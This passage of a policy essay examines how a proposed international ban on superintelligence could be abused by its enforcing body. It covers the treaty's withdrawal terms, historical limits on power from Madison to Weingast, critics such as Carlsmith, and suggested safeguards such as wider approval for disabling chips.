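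Scher and colleagues partly concede this. They want the ban to last as long as necessary but admit that this "may not be practical", and they imagine leaders weighing the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), an essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors proposes planning for a slower race from the start, with the development of superintelligence spread over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

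A treaty could forbid superintelligence indefinitely but let its most intrusive enforcement powers, such as the interviews with researchers, expire every three years unless the members renewed them. If one government blocked renewal, the training limits and the chip monitoring would remain. Inspectors would then find it harder to detect forbidden research, which would weaken the ban, so the drafters might reasonably object. But a failed renewal would do much less harm than the whole treaty lapsing, and officials would have to show every three years that the interviews were finding something.

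### Leaving

Both 2025 drafts let a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. This wording, which comes from older arms control treaties, is an unusually strong safeguard because the Council has no vote on whether such events have occurred. A government that thought the enforcing body had become an instrument of its rivals could say so and withdraw with 12 months' notice.

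The rest of the article removes nearly all the freedom a state would gain by withdrawing. During those 12 months, the departing state must help certify that it will be unable to build or run dangerous AI. It must move all its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a place the enforcing body approves, or permanently disable them. After that, it can still face Protective Actions if credible evidence suggests that it is working toward superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say they found little precedent for such strict terms.

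If Brazil left, the Brazilian company with 2,000 H100s would lose chips worth about $62 million at 2025 prices, and the article doesn't mention compensation. Under the November draft, the United States and China would approve where the chips went, even if Brazil left because of something they had done. Brazil would also have to be left unable to deploy systems "above the Agreement thresholds". Read literally, this includes many ordinary models from 2025 that members could keep using.

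Leaving is made difficult for a good reason, since an easy exit would make the ban pointless. North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions that followed, and a country that left this ban with its data centres intact could start a forbidden training run the next day. But an exit this difficult is of little use to a country that wants to escape an abusive enforcer and has no interest in superintelligence.

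Finke wants a much shorter notice period, for a different reason. If a country outside the treaty began building a large data centre, members would need to be out of the treaty in time to stay ahead of it, and the fastest such project so far took around four months. He would drop the right to leave if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. A year's notice has some value for a country with a grievance because it leaves time to bargain, but the Council could also use that year to punish the country for complaining.

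How much pressure a threat to leave could exert depends almost entirely on which country makes it. If the United States or China threatened to leave, the other would have to take it seriously, because no inspector could make either of them hand over its chips and the ban wouldn't survive without both. A threat from Kenya would achieve very little. If MIRI is right that the ban can work without worldwide membership, the coalition could carry on without Kenya.

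Some countries fall between these extremes because they control something the coalition needs. The Netherlands could threaten to take ASML's machines out of the monitored supply chain, although this would endanger its most valuable company and might provoke an attack. Smaller countries would do better to act together. If 20 of them gave notice of withdrawal on the same day and demanded, for instance, an independent reviewer for accused researchers, the Technical Body would have to strip the data centres of all 20 within a year, and the Council might find it easier to agree to the reviewer.

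## Whether written limits would hold against the enforcer

Twenty small countries could push the Council into accepting an independent reviewer only if each believed that the other nineteen would also give notice. Every limit on a powerful body has this weakness, because somebody has to act when the body breaks it.

### When written limits bind

James Madison discussed the problem in 1788, in number 48 of *The Federalist*, while defending the proposed American constitution. Several state constitutions already divided power among the legislature, the executive and the courts, but the legislatures had taken over the other branches' powers. Madison called these written divisions "parchment barriers" and thought stronger safeguards were needed to back them up.

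Pennsylvania's constitution provided for a Council of Censors, elected every seven years to find out whether anyone had violated it. The Censors met in 1783 and 1784 and found that the legislature had broken it in many ways. Number 50 of *The Federalist* reports that their findings changed very little. Some of the leading Censors had served in the government they were judging, and in one dispute the legislature rejected their reading of the constitution and prevailed. The review conferences in the 2025 drafts could easily have as little effect.

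Breaking a treaty limit has to cost a government something, or the limit won't restrain it for long. Other people will impose that cost only if three things are true:

1. They can see the breach.
2. They have a reason to object that outweighs the trouble of objecting.
3. They have the means to make the offender stop or pay.

If each of these held for half of all abuses, independently of the others, only one abuse in eight would meet any resistance.

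Governments keep many promises that nobody could enforce, because their officials are used to following rules and want other governments to follow them too. Those motives are probably enough to secure routine duties like giving notice before moving chips. They are a weaker restraint on an official who believes that obeying the rule could let somebody destroy humanity.

The political scientist Barry Weingast modelled the last two conditions in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). In the model, a ruler can take something from one or both of two groups of citizens. Each group then decides whether to challenge the ruler, which requires some sacrifice and works only if the other group joins in.

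For example, suppose the ruler takes 3 units from group A, and a challenge costs each group 1 unit. Group A should challenge if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that group B will join. But B has lost nothing, so its only selfish reason to join is that it might be the next victim. If it thinks the chance of that is below one in three, it will stay out, and A will give up too. The ruler can keep abusing A indefinitely by treating B well.

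Weingast's solution is for both groups to agree beforehand which acts they won't tolerate, and to challenge the ruler over any of them, whoever the victim is. A constitution can serve as that agreement. His main example is England in the 1680s, where the Crown could act against the Whigs while it had Tory support. The parties united to replace James II only after he turned on the Tories as well, and then wrote down what neither would accept from a monarch.

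A written limit can matter a great deal, but mostly by showing people when to act together. Clear limits do this better than vague ones. Governments could all recognise a breach of Article XII's ban on annexing territory, but they could argue for years about whether an airstrike was "proportionate".

### Who could see, object and resist

Under the November draft, countries outside the Council would mainly see how they themselves were treated. A Brazilian company that had waited six months for a decision on its application to train a model wouldn't know that an American company had got both signatures in a week, because the Technical Body must send everything it has to Washington and Beijing but has no similar duty to Brazil. People can detect favouritism only by comparing cases, so it may be the hardest abuse for outsiders to prove.

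Reports on the monitoring of researchers would go to the Executive Council. Scher and colleagues suggest protecting them with intelligence agencies' methods, such as the "third party rule", which bars an agency from passing on shared information without the supplier's permission. They note that the rule can keep information even from oversight bodies. The Technical Body may publish details when the Director-General thinks this is necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction, but the article doesn't mention publishing them to expose abuse.

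Other abuses would be obvious. Commercial satellites would photograph a bombed data centre, and a government would notice if someone switched off its chips.

Countries that saw an abuse might still keep quiet, as group B does in Weingast's model. If the Council closed most of India's data centres, the countries that gained the business would have a reason to defend the order. Countries also get their access to AI chips through membership, so a critic would risk losing that access. A government that challenged the enforcing body would also have to explain to its voters why it was obstructing the people whose job is to prevent extinction.

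Registering and concentrating the chips would make resistance harder, and the drafters partly intend this. They write that consolidated assets are "easier to surveil and disable if necessary", which should deter a government from racing to build superintelligence. But disabling the chips of a country that had done nothing wrong would be just as easy. That country would struggle to replace them, since under Article VI the Council must approve any purchase of equipment for making AI chips, even from another member. The Council may also cap the world's annual production of AI chips.

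This loss would be limited for Kenya, which couldn't resist the United States or China by force before a ban either, and whose bargaining power never depended on AI chips. It would be more serious for middle powers such as India, and would grow as their hospitals, banks and armies came to rely on AI.

People inside the two leading countries, the United States and China, might be better placed to resist, though not equally. Congress could refuse to fund the Technical Body, and American courts could hear cases against American officials. China has neither an elected opposition nor independent courts, so domestic resistance would restrain its government far less.

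MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) recommends thinking of the November draft as a defensive military coalition, in which former rivals unite against an urgent common threat. This fits Washington and Beijing quite well, because each would need the other and so be restrained by it. But wartime coalitions can treat neutral countries badly. In 1941, Britain and the Soviet Union invaded neutral Iran to secure its oil and a supply route. The next year, they signed a treaty promising to leave within six months of the war's end.

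British troops left Iran by the March 1946 deadline, but Soviet troops openly stayed. The United States objected because it didn't want Moscow to dominate Iran, and it was powerful enough for Moscow to take seriously. Iran complained to the Security Council, and the Soviet troops left in May. Iran had also offered the Soviet Union an oil concession, so American pressure may not have been the only reason they left. The written limit held because the former allies had fallen out. A small country under the November draft would need a similar quarrel between the United States and China, and it would have no protection from an abuse that suited both.

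### The drafters' defence

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse the centralised chips and the tracking of researchers. But they argue that the present course is far more dangerous, because a private company would probably build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it, with few mechanisms to stop them from making their rule permanent. A ban would prevent this and give the world time to set up institutions to govern the technology. Where a ban gave governments new powers, "multilateral controls, narrow scoping of authority, and transparency measures" would reduce the risk of misuse.

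*AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* warns that automated militaries and bureaucracies could make authoritarian rule more durable than ever before, and counts this among the dangers of the current race. The argument is stronger than the paper's short account suggests, because rulers have always needed soldiers and clerks, who can refuse an order. If machines replaced them, a population could see an abuse and object to it but have no means of resisting. A ban that prevented this would preserve the means of resistance, which is one of the conditions that make written limits work.

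But this defence is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. One to ten people would hold this power only if somebody had solved alignment, and Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to do that. If developers had a 20% chance of succeeding, and half of those successes led to a dictatorship, the present course would carry a 10% risk of dictatorship. A ban would reduce the danger of dictatorship only if its own risk were below 10%. Most of the remaining danger on the present course would be extinction, which is an excellent reason to want a ban but doesn't show that a ban makes dictatorship less likely.

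The three remedies are sensible, but the November articles provide them only weakly. Multilateral control begins with two governments. The Technical Body can widen important definitions if neither objects, and most of the information goes to those two. No article requires the remedies where a ban expands a government's power at home.

In their launch post, Scher and colleagues promised to return to "the threat of authoritarianism enabled by the agreement". They also promised posts on several other subjects, and within a week MIRI had covered training thresholds, secret projects in member countries, countries outside the agreement and the comparison with other arrangements. No post title on its blog up to September 2026 is about authoritarianism, although a post on another subject may discuss it. One project from June 2026 looks at confidential computing as a way to protect privacy during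 monitoring.

### A ban compared with no ban

A ban can be less dangerous than no ban even if nothing constrains the body that enforces it. Suppose the risk of a lasting tyranny is 30% without a ban, 20% under a ban with weak limits, and 8% under a ban with strong ones. The weak ban is then better than no ban, but that is no reason to choose it over the strong one.

Anyone defending weak limits has to show that stronger ones would discourage governments from signing or help violators escape. This may be true of some limits. China might well refuse to join if eight other countries could order an inspection of its military data centres. It is much harder to believe that either power would refuse because an accused researcher got a private hearing. Defenders of weak limits have to make their case for each clause, and it isn't enough to argue that the present course is worse.

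The comparison also changes the longer a ban lasts. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith treats each year of delay as having a downside. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, thinks humanity should prepare to slow or stop AI development. He assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. If a safe superintelligence would eliminate that risk, a year's delay is worthwhile by this measure when it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by more than 0.1 percentage points.

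He leaves the enforcing body out of this calculation. If the enforcer had a 1% chance each year (an invented figure) of becoming a permanent tyranny, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk from AI by more than 1.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. The first few years of safety research might easily achieve that, but the thirtieth might not. Over 30 years, the chance of tyranny would also reach about 26%. The safeguards would therefore matter most late in the ban, when people might have stopped paying attention to them.

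### Critics and replies

*Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025), a post on a personal blog, calls an earlier MIRI paper about halting AI an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap". It objects to chip tracking, compulsory kill switches and centralised data centres, warning that they would give governments unprecedented power and invite corruption. The fear is reasonable, but it leaves open whether every ban would need so much control.

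In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom argued that if a technology made mass destruction easy for almost anyone, preventing disaster might take extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He described a system in which everybody wears a device that continuously records them. Enforcing an AI ban could require something close to this if better algorithms let a home computer train a dangerous model.

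The economist Bryan Caplan worried in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a world government created to handle global dangers could itself become one. The totalitarian states of the twentieth century had freer and richer neighbours, and the comparison made people lose faith in their own system, but a totalitarian world state would have no neighbours. An AI ban falls far short of a world government, but if nearly every country joined, a researcher wronged by the enforcing body might have nowhere to go.

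Carlsmith is the most useful recent critic, partly because he would like restraint to succeed. He finds the mechanisms for controlling chips at least somewhat scary. But he thinks inspectors could be highly confident that nobody anywhere was secretly improving algorithms only if they had a surveillance system that "quickly becomes extremely scary in itself". He expects international controls to bring "unprecedented risks of abuse", because they would have to overcome enormous commercial and geopolitical pressure.

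He also doubts that anyone could be a neutral referee. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies planes without building any, and manufacturers trust it not to pass their secrets to competitors. An international AI agency would employ people from China and the United States, and each government would assume that the other's citizens were sending its secrets home. The two governments might end up pooling their secrets or merging their projects, which would concentrate power even more. The November draft avoids part of this problem by allowing only modest training runs with approved methods. The full problem would arise once governments wanted to approve more advanced AI.

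The forum post *Alignment to evil* warns of abuse when a ban ends. Governments would set the terms for resuming development, so an authoritarian leader could capture the project that followed and use an aligned superintelligence to stay in power. The ban would then have prevented extinction but led to a dystopia. The danger needn't come from a dictatorship. The post also cites a dispute over whether Anthropic may forbid the US military to use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans. This is a strong objection to starting a ban without agreeing how it should end, but a weaker one to having a ban at all, because the same leaders could take over a private project today.

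Carlsmith himself offers some of the best replies. He thinks that by controlling computing power alone, a large coalition could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody would build an AI capable of ending the world. If so, a ban lasting decades would probably require oppressive surveillance, but a short one might not.

Critics may also overestimate how much coercion a ban needs. In one of Carlsmith's examples, the chance of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush has good reason to rush too. But if the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning may not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, because each side wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to.

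Two governments in that position would mostly need reassurance, which inspections can provide without many punishments. Carlsmith warns that this reasoning fails if a leader doesn't believe in the danger. The harshest powers in the drafts are meant for such a leader, so the example supports using them rarely but doesn't show that a ban would never need them.

A ban might even disperse power. Carlsmith points out that governments unconvinced by the alignment problem could still join to stop one country from gaining military supremacy, and that a delay would allow time to build better checks and balances. Neither he nor the drafters claim to know whether this outweighs the concentration of power that enforcement requires. The drafters assert that their plan carries less authoritarian risk, but they never estimate that risk.

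### Changes to the texts, and what they would cost

Carlsmith suggests spreading oversight across several independent bodies, with sunset clauses and transparency rules. He doesn't draft any of these, and whether they worked would depend on the details. In 2006, American government auditors found that the UN's internal watchdog depended on the programmes it audited for part of its funding. A watchdog for an AI ban should therefore have a guaranteed budget, staff from outside the Council, and access to all the Technical Body's records. If it could only investigate and publish, it wouldn't slow enforcement, but more people would know the enforcers' secrets.

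Governments outside the Council also need a way to object that has consequences. In the European Union's mild version, the European Commission must reconsider a proposed law if national parliaments with a third of the votes object that it goes beyond what the EU should do. This happened three times in the procedure's first decade, and the Commission withdrew one proposal and kept the other two.

A stronger rule, inferred from that experience and not taken from a published proposal, would suspend an order if a third of the treaty's members objected. The suspension would last until the Council confirmed the order and published its reasons, for at most 14 days. Delaying an order to stop training could do serious harm, because 10,000 H100s at half speed could finish about six runs of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 14 days. The rule should therefore exclude orders to halt a run, but cover others, such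 as forced mergers of data centres and bans on research methods.

Weingast's model suggests, again by inference, that the treaty could also list a few unmistakable abuses, such as keeping troops in a country for more than 30 days or shutting down a declared data centre for that long without giving a reason. Every member would promise to respond to any of them, whoever the victim was, perhaps by refusing interviews with its own researchers until the abuse stopped. Chip monitoring would continue, but the ban would lose some information during a dispute. The Council would also know that it could shut down a data centre for up to 30 days without triggering the response.

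Scher and colleagues suggest that members could discourage withdrawal by moving important AI infrastructure into other countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. If some American and Chinese data centres stood in Brazil or Switzerland, for example, the host would also have real leverage when the Council abused its power. But a host might seize the chips for its own project, and neither the United States nor China would want to send military work abroad. A superpower could also threaten the host.

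Governments could share control over remote switches more easily. The table compares rules for disabling another country's chips. It assumes each government has a 90% chance of approving a justified order in time and a 20% chance of approving an abusive one, and that they decide independently. The first rule comes from the November draft, which requires both Council members to agree before the Council disables chips. The other two rules and all the numbers are illustrative.

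| Who must approve | Justified order succeeds | Abusive order succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | 81% | 4% |
| Any four of five governments | 92% | 0.7% |
| The United States, China and two of three others | 79% | 0.4% |

The last rule keeps both vetoes and makes abuse about a tenth as likely, while hardly reducing the chance that a justified order succeeds. Real governments wouldn't decide independently, and a superpower could pressure all three of the others at once. Even so, the two leading powers would have to pressure at least one other government, which could tell the rest of the world.

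Removing the surveillance of individual researchers would be the largest concession to the critics, and the one that would weaken the ban most. Carlsmith calculates that if algorithms kept improving at their past rate, a secret project with 10% of a leading developer's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half years. Algorithmic progress would probably slow under a ban, although AIs that do research could speed it up again. Governments that want a ban to last for decades will probably insist on some monitoring of researchers, but those that would settle for a few years could try to do without it.
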